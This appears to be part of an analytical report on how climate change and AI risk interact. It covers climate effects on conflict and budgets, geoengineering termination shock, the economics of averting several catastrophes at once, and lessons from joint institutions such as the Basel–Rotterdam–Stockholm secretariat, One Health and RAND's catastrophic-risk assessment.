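A single disaster can ruin a small country's finances. Hurricane Maria caused damage and losses worth 226% of Dominica's annual GDP in 2017. Estimates of long-run losses for large economies vary enormously. A 2024 paper in *Nature* by Maximilian Kotz and two colleagues implied a loss of about 62% of world output by 2100 if emissions stayed high. Critics found that faulty data from Uzbekistan had inflated the result, and that the estimate fell to about 23% without those data. The journal retracted the paper in December 2025. A 23% loss would still greatly reduce governments' tax revenue, though it is measured against a richer future world, not today's.

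The effect on food prices is smaller but comes sooner. A separate study by Kotz and economists at the European Central Bank estimated that by 2035 higher temperatures could add between 0.9 and 3.2 percentage points a year to food inflation worldwide. Voters notice food prices, and a government losing support over them has less freedom to do anything unpopular.

Disasters forced people to leave their homes about 46 million times in 2024, according to the Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre. Most stayed in their own countries, and many went home within weeks. The World Bank projected in 2021 that slower changes, such as failing water supplies, could lead between 44 million and 216 million people to move within their own countries by 2050. The range is wide mainly because the number depends on future emissions and on how well poor countries develop.

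Researchers have argued most about conflict. In 2013 Solomon Hsiang and two colleagues pooled 60 studies and concluded that unusually warm or wet conditions make violence more common. When the climate departed from normal by one standard deviation, roughly an ordinary bad year, violence between individuals rose by 4% and conflict between groups by 14%. Halvard Buhaug and many colleagues replied that the studies measured such different things, from street fights to civil wars, that an average of their results meant little. They considered the evidence mixed and inconclusive.

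Some people from both sides of that argument later took part in a joint exercise, which Katharine Mach and colleagues published in 2019. Its eleven experts estimated that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the previous century. They estimated a 13% chance that climate would substantially increase that risk with 2 °C of warming, and a 26% chance with 4 °C. They also agreed that poverty, inequality between groups and weak governments had mattered more.

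This is probably the fairest summary available, but it is based on expert judgement, not measurement. It also suggests that drought contributes to war mostly in poor countries with weak governments. Companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading AI systems, and drought is very unlikely to cause a civil war in either country.

### From a strained government to worse control of AI

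To reach AI, the argument needs several more steps, and these have much less evidence behind them.

| Step | How well supported |
|---|---|
| Warming damages budgets, raises food prices and displaces people | Measured for past events, with wide disagreement about the future |
| These pressures contribute to armed conflict within countries | Some evidence of a modest effect |
| Climate pressures make the great powers more hostile to each other | Conjecture |
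| Rivalry makes governments and companies deploy AI with less care | Plausible, and companies do race each other, but nobody has shown that climate plays a part |
| Governments in an emergency adopt automated systems too quickly | A few known cases, none of which involved climate disasters or advanced AI |
| Climate costs leave AI regulators short of money and staff | Conjecture, and more likely in poor countries than in rich ones |

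The limited evidence tends to show rivalry damaging climate cooperation rather than warming causing rivalry. In August 2022, China suspended climate talks with the United States in response to a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives. Climate pressures could still worsen relations between major powers, for example if they fought over rivers or over who should take in displaced people. But the competition over AI already has strong causes in chips, money and armies, so warming would have to intensify it a lot to make much difference to AI safety.

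Hasty deployment is easier to illustrate. When Covid-19 closed schools in 2020, England cancelled its main school-leaving exams, and the exam regulator used a statistical formula to adjust teachers' predicted grades, lowering nearly 40% of them. Students protested, and the government abandoned the formula within days. In ordinary times, officials would have had years to test such a system. A long run of heatwaves could similarly push an electricity company to give an AI model control of its grid before anyone had checked how the model behaves in an emergency. That is conjecture too, but an electricity regulator would be well placed to look for it.

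The claim that climate damage would weaken AI regulators is doubtful in rich countries, because regulating AI costs little. In 2023 Britain gave its new AI taskforce an initial £100 million, roughly 0.01% of what its government spends in a year. Floods would have to do extraordinary damage before Britain could no longer afford that. Skilled staff and ministers' time are scarcer than money, but flood engineering and AI testing rarely need the same people.

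Climate disasters are more likely to weaken a poor country's ability to handle AI risk. A government that has just lost a year's income to a hurricane will probably not pay for experts on AI-enabled fraud or cyberattacks. Its citizens would then have less protection against misuse of AI, but this would do little to change how companies in California or Beijing train their models. Money for disaster relief and help with computer security would meet the need quite well, and separate agencies could provide the two.

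AI could plausibly weaken many governments' response to climate change, but the effect of warming on the control of the most advanced AI looks weak for now. A strong feedback between the two risks would require both effects to be strong. The second effect could grow if warming turned out much worse than expected, or if many more countries, including some with fragile governments, began to build advanced AI.

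### Whether worry about one risk displaces worry about another

One risk could also weaken the response to the other by drawing attention away from it, without damaging anyone's budget or starting a war. This could happen if people can worry about only so much, an idea psychologists call the "finite pool of worry".

Covid-19 provided a natural test of whether a new threat reduces concern about climate change. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and in June 2020, after the first wave of the pandemic. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen. Apart from a small shift, the survey's measures did not change, according to Local News Matters' *Does climate change concern drop during a global pandemic* (2021).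 In June 2020, respondents rated climate change as a bigger threat than Covid-19.

The survey had no comparison group, so concern might have risen further without the pandemic. Earlier studies in the United States and Britain had suggested, by contrast, that Covid-19 was displacing worry about the climate, but their samples were small, according to The Psychologist. A study of Twitter posts from 2019 to 2021, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022), also found that climate posts became less negative, fearful and angry as Covid-19 cases and deaths rose. The calmer tone may reflect less worry, or the angriest people may have been busy posting about the pandemic while caring just as much about warming.

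Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran a more controlled test on a different pair of worries. They tested whether talk of human extinction distracts people from harm that AI already does, such as bias and misinformation, as critics often complain. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, they randomly showed participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms, or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout.

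Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than surveys taken before and after an event. But reading a few headlines is much weaker exposure than years of news about AI, and participants could rate every risk as serious without giving anything up. Even if people stay worried, they may not act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for groups that campaign on AI, argue that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that people respond more to threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health.

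Neither the experiment nor the survey compared climate change with AI. Still, their results suggest that ordinary people probably won't stop caring about one because they hear more about the other, so campaigners on the two issues have little reason to treat each other as rivals for public concern.

Ministers have limited time to act on risks, even when they remain worried about all of them. Public concern about the climate held up in 2020, but the organisers of that year's UN climate conference postponed it by a year because of the pandemic. Much of the reason was practical, since thousands of delegates could not travel safely, but the delay shows that climate diplomacy can stall while public concern stays the same. Researchers could test for the same effect between climate change and AI by checking whether parliaments spend fewer hours on AI bills in the months after a major flood, or fewer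 on climate bills after a major cyberattack.

### When a collapse interrupts geoengineering

The clearest compound catastrophe in the literature involves using aircraft to spray reflective particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather. This could cool the planet, but nobody has yet done it on a large scale. The particles fall out within a few years, so someone has to keep spraying. Meanwhile, carbon dioxide may keep building up while the spraying hides the resulting warming.

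Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013), in *Double Catastrophe*, ask what would happen if the world were spraying aerosols into the stratosphere to cool the planet, and a pandemic or nuclear war left it unable to continue. Temperatures would climb by around 2 °C per decade, about seven times the present rate, towards the level they would have reached without the spraying. The survivors would already be farming by hand, with little fuel or fertiliser and hardly any trade. The right crop for their region might change every few years, and they would have lost the climate scientists who could tell them what to plant. Baum and colleagues can't rule out extinction, though they stress that this part of the scenario is exploratory. The survivors might also adapt and rebuild.

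They turn the scenario into a rule for deciding whether to spray at all. They assume that uninterrupted spraying is safe, and that people would stop it abruptly only after a collapse, because everyone would know how harmful stopping is. In simplified form, the reduction in the risk of permanently losing advanced civilisation is then:

**P(R) × P(loss given R) − P(D) × P(loss given D)**

R is ordinary climate change, without spraying or any other catastrophe. D is a catastrophe that people would recover from if it happened alone, but might not if the spraying stopped as well. Under this rule, spraying makes sense if the result is above zero.

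Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of D this century is 10%, which leaves 90% for R. Suppose ordinary climate change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending civilisation for good, and the double catastrophe has a 1 in 50 chance. The first term is then 0.09% and the second is 0.2%, so spraying would raise the overall risk. If the chance of D were only 3%, the terms would be 0.097% and 0.06%, and spraying would lower it. With these numbers, the answer changes when the chance of D is just under 5%. People who study only the climate cannot tell whether the actual chance is above or below that threshold.

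That is the best argument in this literature for studying several risks together, and Baum makes it directly in *When Global Catastrophes Collide*, published in Scientific American. Anyone deciding whether to spray needs to know how likely the other catastrophes are, and AI could now make them more likely, for example by helping someone design a pathogen. Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, also call for rigorous study of how spraying could go wrong.

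Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, think the danger is smaller than people usually assume. Temperatures would rise rapidly only if the spraying were hiding a lot of warming, stopped suddenly, and stayed off for many months. If it were hiding only a few tenths of a degree, people could stop at once without a severe shock. They could also phase out a larger programme over about 50 years for each degree of cooling, which would keep the extra warming to 0.2 °C per decade.

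If the spraying stopped suddenly, any country with spare aircraft could restart it before temperatures rose much. About 92% of the particles would still be in place after a month and more than half after eight months, and the oceans warm slowly.

Parker and Irvine also calculate how large an economic collapse would make continuing unaffordable. They assume a cost of $50 billion in the first year, which would be 1% of a world economy of $5 trillion. The economy they used for comparison was worth about $62 trillion, so it would have to shrink by more than 90% to reach that size. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's GDP by 21%.

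This is a strong reply to the idea that a recession or a regional war would be enough to end the spraying, but it is weaker against the case Baum and colleagues care about most, because a government that can afford the spraying may still be unable to organise it. After a nuclear war, a government might have the money on paper but no working airfields, or might need every aircraft to deliver food. Parker and Irvine accept that a global catastrophe could end the spraying, and that the second shock could make survival much harder. They also admit that countries sometimes neglect obvious precautions, as Japan did before the tsunami at Fukushima.

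AI also matters to their argument because a cyberattack might conceivably stop the whole system at once, whereas a physical attack would have to disable hundreds of aircraft at many airfields. If engineers restored the system after two months, about 85% of the particles would still be in the air and the climate would hardly have changed. An attack that took several years to undo would be far more dangerous, especially if every country used the same control software. The programme's managers could guard against most of this by keeping spare aircraft in several countries and making sure that crews could fly them without shared software. They would need advice from people who understand AI-enabled attacks, but they would not need any authority over AI.

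## What follows for decisions when several catastrophes threaten at once

Spraying particles to cool the planet is only one of the decisions that depend on several risks at once. Probability theory and economics can show how these decisions depend on one another, but not how large the real risks are. The numbers in the examples below are invented unless a source is named.

### How much one risk adds to another

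In *The Precipice*, Ord calls anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe an existential risk factor. A security factor lowers that probability, as the EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* explains. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he would measure a risk factor by how many percentage points removing it for the coming century would reduce total existential risk. People can then compare a risk factor such as war between great powers directly with a risk such as an asteroid strike.

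Suppose a climate crisis has a 30% chance of happening this century. Without it, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5%. With it, governments are distracted and short of money, and the chance is 8%. The overall chance of an AI catastrophe is then:

**0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 5% = 5.9%**

Pressing the button would lower the AI risk from 5.9% to 5%, so the climate crisis adds 0.9 percentage points. About 85% of the AI risk would remain.

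A safety programme that cut AI risk by a fifth, with or without a climate crisis, would lower it from 5.9% to about 4.7%. That is a bigger reduction than the 0.9 points gained by preventing the climate crisis, though preventing the crisis would have many other benefits. A government could also gain the full 0.9 points by protecting its AI safety work during a climate crisis, for example with a budget that ministers can't divert to flood relief. Preventing the crisis would then not reduce AI risk any further. This is what Ord means when he says that risk factors overlap, so their separate contributions don't have to add up to the total.

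Ord guessed that removing the threat of great-power war would eliminate about a tenth of all existential risk, and that climate change, as a risk factor, adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He called these guesses very rough. He also worried that people would abuse the idea of risk factors, since almost any good cause, including better schools, lowers existential risk a little. Someone who already wanted to work on schools could use the idea to avoid asking whether other work would lower the risk more.

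A forum comment, *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, points out that the relationship runs both ways in terms of probability. In the example, both catastrophes happen in 2.4% of cases, which is 41% of the cases with an AI catastrophe. Learning that an AI catastrophe had happened would therefore raise the probability of a climate crisis from 30% to 41%, although AI did nothing to the climate. The same figures could also arise if rivalry between great powers caused both. In that case, pressing the climate button might leave the AI risk at 5.9%. Ord's button is a better test than a correlation because it measures what would change if someone acted.

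### When catastrophes tend to strike together

A link can also make two catastrophes coincide more often without making either one more likely. Suppose each has a 10% chance:

| How they are related | At least one happens | Both happen |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 19% | 1% |
| When one happens, the other follows half the time | 15% | 5% |
| They always coincide | 10% | 10% |

The average number of catastrophes is the same in every row. As the link between the two risks gets stronger, fewer futures contain any catastrophe, but more contain both.

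Whether the link raises or lowers the danger depends on what people can survive. If either catastrophe alone would end civilisation, their coinciding nearly halves the danger, from 19% to 10%. If people could recover from one but not from both, the link makes the danger ten times larger. The drought and the blackout were an example of the second case, because the grain reserve could cover either but not both.

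This holds even when one catastrophe helps cause the other. In the earlier example, the chance of at least one of the two catastrophes is 33.5% whether or not a climate crisis raises the AI risk. If it does, the additional AI catastrophes occur only in futures that already have a climate crisis, so the chance of both rises from 1.5% to 2.4%.

EA Forum's *Compound existential risk* uses the deadliest accident in aviation history as an example. Two planes collided on a runway after a terrorist attack at another airport had caused flights to be diverted there. The resulting congestion prevented planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off, and the attack caused the crash only because it disabled this safeguard. People looking for dangerous links between climate change and AI could start with safeguards that both might disable.

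Ord is sceptical of arguments that rest on double catastrophes. Two independent events that each have a 1 in 100 chance will coincide only 1 time in 10,000, so the double event has to be vastly worse to matter much. He accepts that a strong correlation would change this. If the first event had a 50% chance of being followed by the second, the chance of both would be 1 in 200, fifty times higher. His objection therefore depends on how strongly the two risks are linked, and the evidence that warming makes advanced AI harder to control is weak so far.

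The general argument for worrying about connections is stronger. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that independent local shocks mostly average out, while connected ones can reinforce one another. For example, if 100 farming regions each have an independent 10% chance of a failed harvest, about ten will fail in a typical year, and the chance that 25 or more fail is below 1 in 10,000. If all the regions fail together or not at all, there is a 10% chance of losing every harvest. The paper also warns that this danger may not show up in past data, as happened in finance during the calm decades before 2008.

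However, it goes too far in claiming that interdependence raises the probability of ruin "ultimately to the point of certainty". *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) models connected networks, such as power grids, in which an overloaded part passes its load to its neighbours. A few connections between two networks made the largest failures less likely, because each network could pass some of its load to the other. Too many connections gave failures new routes and made the largest ones worse. The best number lay in between and differed for networks of different capacity. Governments are not power grids, but the model shows that more connections don't always mean more danger.

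How much extra a government should spend on prevention also depends on its preferences. *Risk aversion with two risks for state-dependent utilities* (2026) proves that a decision-maker facing two correlated risks should spend more on prevention if, roughly, the risks are correlated in a particular way and the decision-maker prefers misfortunes to be spread out rather than combined. Most people probably have that preference.

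### Why averting everything can be a mistake

An ordinary cost-benefit test tells a government to avert a catastrophe if doing so is worth more than it costs. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that this test can fail when there are several threats, each big enough to affect how rich the whole society is. Their model uses three quantities:

- **w**, willingness to pay, is the largest share of its consumption that society would give up, now and forever, to be rid of a threat.
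- **t**, the cost, is the share that it would actually have to give up, as a permanent tax.
- **h**, risk aversion, measures how much more an extra dollar matters when people are poorer. If h is 2, halving people's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to them.

Economists often put h between 2 and 5. For any h above 1, the benefit and cost of averting a threat, measured in welfare, are:

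**B = (1 − w)^(1 − h) − 1**

**K = (1 − t)^(1 − h) − 1**

The government should then choose the set of threats that gives the highest value of:

**(1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of the (1 + K)s)**

Doing nothing scores 1. The benefits add up while the costs multiply, so each extra project is harder to justify.

Suppose there are two identical threats, h is 2, society would pay 20% of its consumption to avert either one, and averting either costs 18%. Then B is 0.25 and K is about 0.22.

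| Threats averted | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| One | 1.25 ÷ 1.2195 | 1.025 |
| Both | 1.5 ÷ 1.4872 | 1.009 |

Each project passes the ordinary test, since 20% is more than 18%. Averting both catastrophes is better than averting neither, but averting only one is best.

Averting either threat is worth 20% of consumption while the other remains. The other catastrophe might leave society much poorer, and a poorer society would suffer more from a further loss. Once the government has averted one threat, that poorer future is less likely, so averting the second is worth only about 16.7% of consumption, which is less than the 18% it costs.

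Martin and Pindyck express this as a hurdle. If the government is going to avert threat 1, it should also avert threat 2 only if B₂ ÷ K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁. In the example, B₂ ÷ K₂ is about 1.14, which falls short of the required 1.25. The hurdle depends on the benefit of the first project, not its cost. A cheap AI policy that removed a large danger would therefore raise the hurdle for climate policy a lot, even if it took hardly any money from the climate budget.

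A government that deals with the biggest threat first and then considers the rest can miss the best choice. In one of the paper's examples, society would pay half its consumption to avert the first of three threats, and doing so would cost a third of consumption. It would pay 37.5% to avert either of the others, at a cost of 20% each. If the government could avert only one, it should choose the first, which scores 1.33, where higher is better. Averting all three scores 1.37. Averting only the two smaller threats scores highest, at 1.41.

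The answer also depends heavily on h. Martin and Pindyck tried their method on seven threats: a mega-virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. They assumed that a climate catastrophe had a 0.4% chance of striking each year, would cut consumption by 20% on average, and would cost 4% of consumption to avert. With h at 2, it was best to avert everything except earthquakes and the climate catastrophe. With h at 4, it was best to avert the climate catastrophe too, but no longer bioterrorism or storms. Martin and Pindyck stress that these numbers are rough, and AI isn't among the seven threats. Still, the example shows that two governments that agreed on every fact could make opposite decisions about climate change if they disagreed about h.

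The ordinary test still gives the right answer if the projects are small and few, or if h is exactly 1. It also works if both costs and benefits change the growth rate of consumption instead of its level. Martin and Pindyck consider this a less reasonable way to model costs, but it might suit some AI policies. For example, slowing AI development could mainly reduce society's future growth rather than take a fixed share of what it consumes today.

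### If the threats are linked

In the basic model, catastrophes are assumed to strike independently, and the government is assumed to know their likelihood, their size and the cost of averting them. Each kind is also assumed to be able to recur and to be equally likely every year, though Martin and Pindyck admit that a climate catastrophe probably becomes more likely over time. For AI, the cost is the hardest of these to estimate, since nobody knows what it would take to avert a catastrophe or whether money alone could do it.

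The paper does cover policies that help with two threats at once. Suppose society would pay 10% of its consumption to avert either of two threats, h is 2, and a single programme that averts both costs 15%. An office that counted only one benefit would score the programme at 0.94 and reject it, while one that counted both would score it at 1.04 and accept it. So looking at threats separately can lead a government to do too little as well as too much. This is probably the best reason to assess climate and AI projects together, because measures such as a bigger grain reserve or manual controls on power grids would help in many kinds of disaster.

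Martin and Pindyck's formula gives a rough idea of what would happen if one catastrophe could set off another, though they do not model this case. If averting the first of the two identical threats also removed a fifth of the danger from the second, averting only the first would score 1.066 instead of 1.025, while averting both would still score 1.009. The link makes it clearer which threat to avert and weakens the case for paying to avert the other as well. The calculation leaves out the extra damage when two catastrophes hit at the same time, which would make it even more valuable to avert the one that sets off the other.

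The model fits AI risk badly if the worst outcome is extinction. With h above 1, the loss of welfare grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, so a threat of extinction would outweigh all the others, however unlikely it was. Martin and Pindyck avoid this by assuming that extreme losses are rare enough to keep the expected loss of welfare finite.

When catastrophes only make people poorer, averting one makes it less worthwhile to avert the next. This can reverse for extinction risks, where it makes more sense to look at the chance of survival. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of ending humanity and a second, independent threat has a 10% chance. Humanity's chance of surviving both is 72%. Removing the second threat raises this to 80%, a gain of 8 percentage points. If the AI threat were already gone, removing the second would raise the chance from 90% to 100%, a gain of 10 points. Averting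 one extinction risk makes it more worthwhile to avert the other because humanity is more likely to be around to benefit. Anyone who uses these results to argue about climate and AI budgets therefore has to say which kind of catastrophe they mean.

### One comparison, separate regulators

These results are about which set of projects to choose, not who should run them. A finance ministry could choose the set after asking the climate and AI departments what each project would cost, what it would achieve, and how it would affect the other risk. With seven threats there are 128 possible sets, and with twenty about a million, which a computer can check in seconds. The ministry would then set the budgets, and the two departments could keep regulating power stations and AI models under separate laws.

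Merging the regulators would not guarantee a better choice. A single climate and AI agency that evaluated each project in isolation would still make the mistake of averting both threats in the 20% example. Two separate agencies could choose correctly, even without consulting each other, if the finance ministry had evaluated the projects together.

No international body controls the world's budgets the way a finance ministry controls a country's, but separate governments and charities can still base their spending on the same comparison of risks. EA Forum's *Total existential risk* explains that if existential catastrophes are all about equally bad, people can compare them by how much each adds to the total risk. Ord suggests imagining the ideal way to divide the world's spending, then using one's own money to bring actual spending closer to it. If nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce,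 he would divide the money in proportion to each risk's share of the total.

*A critique of The Precipice* objects that Ord does not justify this rule, and that its original source offers it only as a conjecture. The critique also argues that people do know something about which risks are easier to reduce. Engineered pandemics, for example, are much better understood than the problem of making AI safe. Martin and Pindyck's model suggests that where prevention is all or nothing, dividing the money in proportion could leave every project half-finished. Dividing it makes more sense when the first dollars spent on each risk achieve the most, which seems likely for research but less so for a treaty that works only if every major power joins.

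A shared international office could publish these comparisons for several values of h, so that each government could use its own value. Shared authority would need a further justification, such as climate and AI regulators having to adjust their rules to each other too often, or in too much detail, to coordinate through budgets and exchanged estimates.

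## How joined-up institutions have performed

No institution has governed climate change and AI together, so the evidence comes from attempts to govern other problems jointly. These attempts probably make joint governance look more effective than it generally would be, because governments mostly try it where the problems already overlap and the same officials handle both. If the gains are modest in these easier cases, they are likely to be smaller for climate change and AI.

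### Three chemicals treaties, one secretariat

The Basel Convention of 1989 controls shipments of hazardous waste between countries. The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 lets countries use shared information to decide whether to import certain dangerous chemicals. The Stockholm Convention of 2001 bans or restricts persistent organic pollutants, poisons that break down very slowly. The treaties often cover the same substances. For example, an electrical transformer full of toxic oil can fall under the Stockholm Convention while it is in use and under the Basel Convention once someone ships it abroad as scrap.

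By 2005 all three treaties had offices in Geneva, each with its own managers, lawyers and computer systems. Switzerland, the host country, thought this risked duplication and contradictory policies. In 2006 it proposed a single head for the three offices, but other governments rejected the idea and set up a working group instead, according to IISD's *Building an effective future proof international chemicals and waste regime*. Integration then went ahead in small steps. The treaties got a joint head in 2011, a largely merged secretariat in 2012, and joint meetings from 2013. Each treaty still has its own members and takes its own decisions. In *Lessons Learned from the BRS Conventions Synergies Process*, Boljkovac, Schally and Dodds (2026) think this caution, along with a promise that the changes would not increase costs, kept the support of wary governments.

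The UN Environment Programme and the Food and Agriculture Organization commissioned an early evaluation. Risby and Amador (2013), in *Review of the arrangements adopted pursuant to the "Synergies Decisions"*, report that the secretariat expected to save $2.3 million to $2.6 million over 2012 and 2013. They could not check this because nobody had recorded a baseline. Reorganising the offices had also delayed the joint work it was meant to make easier. Some countries had set up committees to connect their ministries, but Risby and Amador found no observable improvement in how countries carried out the treaties. They considered it too early to judge results and asked for another evaluation in 2016.

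For that second evaluation, consultants interviewed 100 people and received about 150 survey responses, according to the BRS Conventions' *2017 Review of arrangements*. Boljkovac and colleagues summarise it as finding that the merger had brought clear organisational benefits, but that these were gradual improvements in management rather than a transformation. Their modest assessment is fairly convincing because they want to extend the model to biodiversity treaties.

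The management benefits seem real. A participant in the merger writes in *How Clustering Multilateral Environmental Agreements Can Bring Multiple Benefits to the Environment* (Global Issues, 2025) that replacing three executives with one saved money and made the work more coherent. A small country can also send one delegation to one set of meetings instead of three. But the merger didn't relieve the shortage of money and laboratories in poorer countries, which Boljkovac and colleagues describe as a persistent obstacle to carrying out the Stockholm Convention.

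Joint meetings were also slow to settle the hardest political question, what to do about countries that break the rules. The Rotterdam Convention got a compliance procedure only in 2019, after its members gave up on consensus and voted. The Stockholm Convention got one in 2023, eighteen years after its first conference.

Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) describes how governments at that year's joint meetings agreed to eliminate the pesticide chlorpyrifos under the Stockholm Convention, with a long list of temporary exemptions. Days later, they failed to agree under the Rotterdam Convention to share information about it when it is traded. The two treaties shared a secretariat and met in the same city in the same fortnight, but a few producer countries could still block a decision under one of them.

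Climate change and AI have much less in common than these treaties do, and they have no equivalent of the old transformer. Merging their secretariats would save some rent and legal fees, but it would spare few delegates a trip, because few attend both kinds of meeting. The chemicals merger had everything in its favour and still took about eight years.

### One Health

One Health is the idea that the health of people, animals and ecosystems is connected, so officials should look after them together. Many human diseases come from animals, and a farmer who gives chickens too many antibiotics can breed bacteria that doctors cannot treat.

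FAO, UNEP, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) work together under the One Health Joint Plan of Action. The plan originally covered 2022 to 2026, and the four agencies have extended it to 2029, according to WOAH's *Quadripartite collaboration extends the One Health Joint Plan of Action to 2029*.

The partnership has no authority over governments. FAO's *One Health* describes its role as supporting members, coordinating, building capacity and promoting the approach at international events. It can recommend that a country test wild birds for influenza, but it cannot require the tests or pay for most of them.

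The partnership's achievements so far are mostly activities. FAO says its recent term as chair strengthened the joint plan and promoted surveillance that follows diseases across people, animals and the environment. Better surveillance could matter a lot, but promoting it isn't evidence that anyone has caught an outbreak earlier. FAO's *One Health* (2025) also cites the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which addresses resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs. But governments negotiated that agreement through WHO, and it is hard to tell how much the partnership influenced them.

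In April 2026, FAO's director-general warned that gaps in capacity and a lack of reliable funding were still holding back progress (IASVN's *FAO Director-General calls for accelerated action on One Health agenda* (2026)). The agencies extended the five-year joint plan by three years before reviewing what it had achieved. They plan to carry out that review during the extension, as NutraIngredients' *One Health action plan extension puts nutrition and environmental resilience on agenda* (2026) reports.

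Local projects provide better evidence. In Chad, researchers found nomadic camps where vets had vaccinated the cattle but no child was fully vaccinated. Health workers then began travelling with the vets and sharing their vehicles and refrigerators, which reached more children and, the researchers estimated, saved about 15% of running costs. The project worked because the teams could vaccinate children and cattle on the same trip.

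The partnership resembles the coordination that moderate supporters of joint governance want for climate change and AI. But it has an advantage that climate and AI officials would lack, because vets and doctors face the same problem when a virus jumps from a pig to a farmer. The nearest equivalent for climate change and AI is probably an electricity grid that either a heatwave or a cyberattack could bring down. Joint work between grid engineers and computer security staff might therefore achieve more than joint work between climate and AI diplomats.

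### The World Environment Organization

Around 2000, several researchers and governments proposed a much more ambitious body, a World Environment Organization. In one of the best-known cases for it, the political scientist Frank Biermann noted that health and labour each had a specialised UN agency, while the environment had only UNEP, a small programme with little influence over the many environmental treaties. He argued that a stronger organisation could coordinate the treaties' separate secretariats, draft new agreements for governments to consider, and help poorer countries with money and expertise. To reassure both rich and poor countries, he suggested that decisions should need a majority of each group.

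Adil Najam, another scholar of environmental politics, replied in 2003 that this was "organizational tinkering". In his view, the main problem was that poorer countries had agreed to protect the environment in return for help with development, but rich countries had delivered much less help than they promised. He thought a new organisation would not make them keep that promise. He also thought UNEP had done well with its limited resources, and that years of negotiation over a replacement would distract governments from the more important dispute over development help.

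At the Rio+20 conference in 2012, governments decided not to turn the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) into a specialised agency. The European Union and many African countries wanted the change, but the United States and others opposed it. The compromise opened UNEP's 58-member governing body to every UN member state but gave UNEP no authority over environmental treaties.

In *Post-Rio+20 Review of Environmental Governance within the United Nations System*, the UN inspectors Inomata and Cazeau (2014) found real improvements but judged that most of their unit's earlier criticisms still applied, including the lack of a clear division of labour. For example, the treaties on climate, biodiversity and desertification reported to the UN General Assembly every year but not regularly to UNEP's new assembly.

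The inspectors reported that multilateral funding for environmental work rose from $1.8 billion in 2006 to $4 billion in 2012 without a World Environment Organization, so fragmentation did not stop governments from paying. But the inspectors also found no reliable record of how the agencies had divided that money among activities, which is the kind of disorder Biermann wanted a central body to fix.

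The organisation Biermann and Najam disagreed about doesn't exist, so the chemicals treaties offer only a partial test of their arguments. That test suggests each was partly right. Joining the treaties' secretariats reduced duplication, as Biermann would expect, but left the political disputes largely intact, as Najam would. Cihon and colleagues raise an objection like Najam's to centralising AI governance. If the underlying problem is rivalry between powerful countries, a new body could use up scarce political attention and draw talks away from more experienced forums.

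Governments have been unwilling to put even their environmental treaties under one organisation, although many of the same ministers handle them. Creating a single authority over emissions and AI would be a much larger step for them.

### One register for every disaster

National governments have gone further in handling unrelated threats together. In all-hazards planning, officials prepare both for particular causes of disaster and for the effects that many disasters share, such as power cuts, blocked roads and full hospitals.

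The 2023 edition of Britain's National Risk Register covered 89 risks, from floods to attacks on undersea cables. For each one, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", estimate its likelihood, and score its impact from 1 to 5 based on deaths, costs and disruption. Planners then look for effects that several risks share. If a storm, a cyberattack and a fuel shortage could each leave a city without power for three days, a hospital can prepare for all three with the same generator, without having to predict which will come first.

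Officials using this method mostly score one scenario at a time, so they can easily miss a drought followed by a blackout. The top score for deaths also begins at just over 1,000, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people would get the same score as one that killed 20 million. This scale is reasonable for deciding how many generators to buy, but it can't be used to compare global catastrophes.

The 2023 edition classed both climate change and AI as chronic risks, slow pressures that can make many emergencies worse, and left them out of the main scoring. A government has therefore already covered both in one document without merging the departments responsible for them.

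Countries have also agreed on broad international plans for disasters, but many have been slow to act on them. Kim Moloney, in E-International Relations (2025), notes delays in building disaster planning into national budgets, ten years after governments adopted the current framework.

### RAND's assessment of six catastrophes

The United States tried to extend this kind of planning to much larger disasters. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of a defence bill, told the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess the risks of global catastrophe and human extinction over the next 30 years. They must repeat the assessment at least every ten years. The act also requires a plan for keeping people alive and supplied with basic services after a catastrophe, and an exercise to test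 it.

The department asked RAND, an American research organisation, to write the assessment, which appeared in October 2024. It covered asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, severe climate change and AI. RAND found that human activity was driving the last four, and that overall global catastrophic risk had been growing. It named several influences the risks share, including the speed of technological change, weak international coordination, and the way one hazard can worsen another.

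This report is probably the closest thing yet to a shared official assessment of climate change and AI. One team wrote it in under two years, without a treaty or a permanent international office. But there are still no past AI catastrophes to learn from, and putting the risks in one volume makes that gap easier to see without filling it.

The government has taken little public action on the report. As of late 2026, it does not seem to have published the plan or held the exercise that the act requires. In March 2025, President Trump ordered officials to move infrastructure policy from an all-hazards approach to a "risk-informed" one, which would concentrate on selected threats. The order kept the idea of comparing risks, since it also called for a national risk register. Three months later, he said he wanted to phase out FEMA, one of the two bodies responsible for carrying out the act.

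The law in this case named two "risk owners" for global catastrophes, as supporters of joint governance often call for, but the follow-up still depended on whether the president was interested. An international office would depend in the same way on the interest of nearly two hundred governments.

### What Covid-19 showed about general plans

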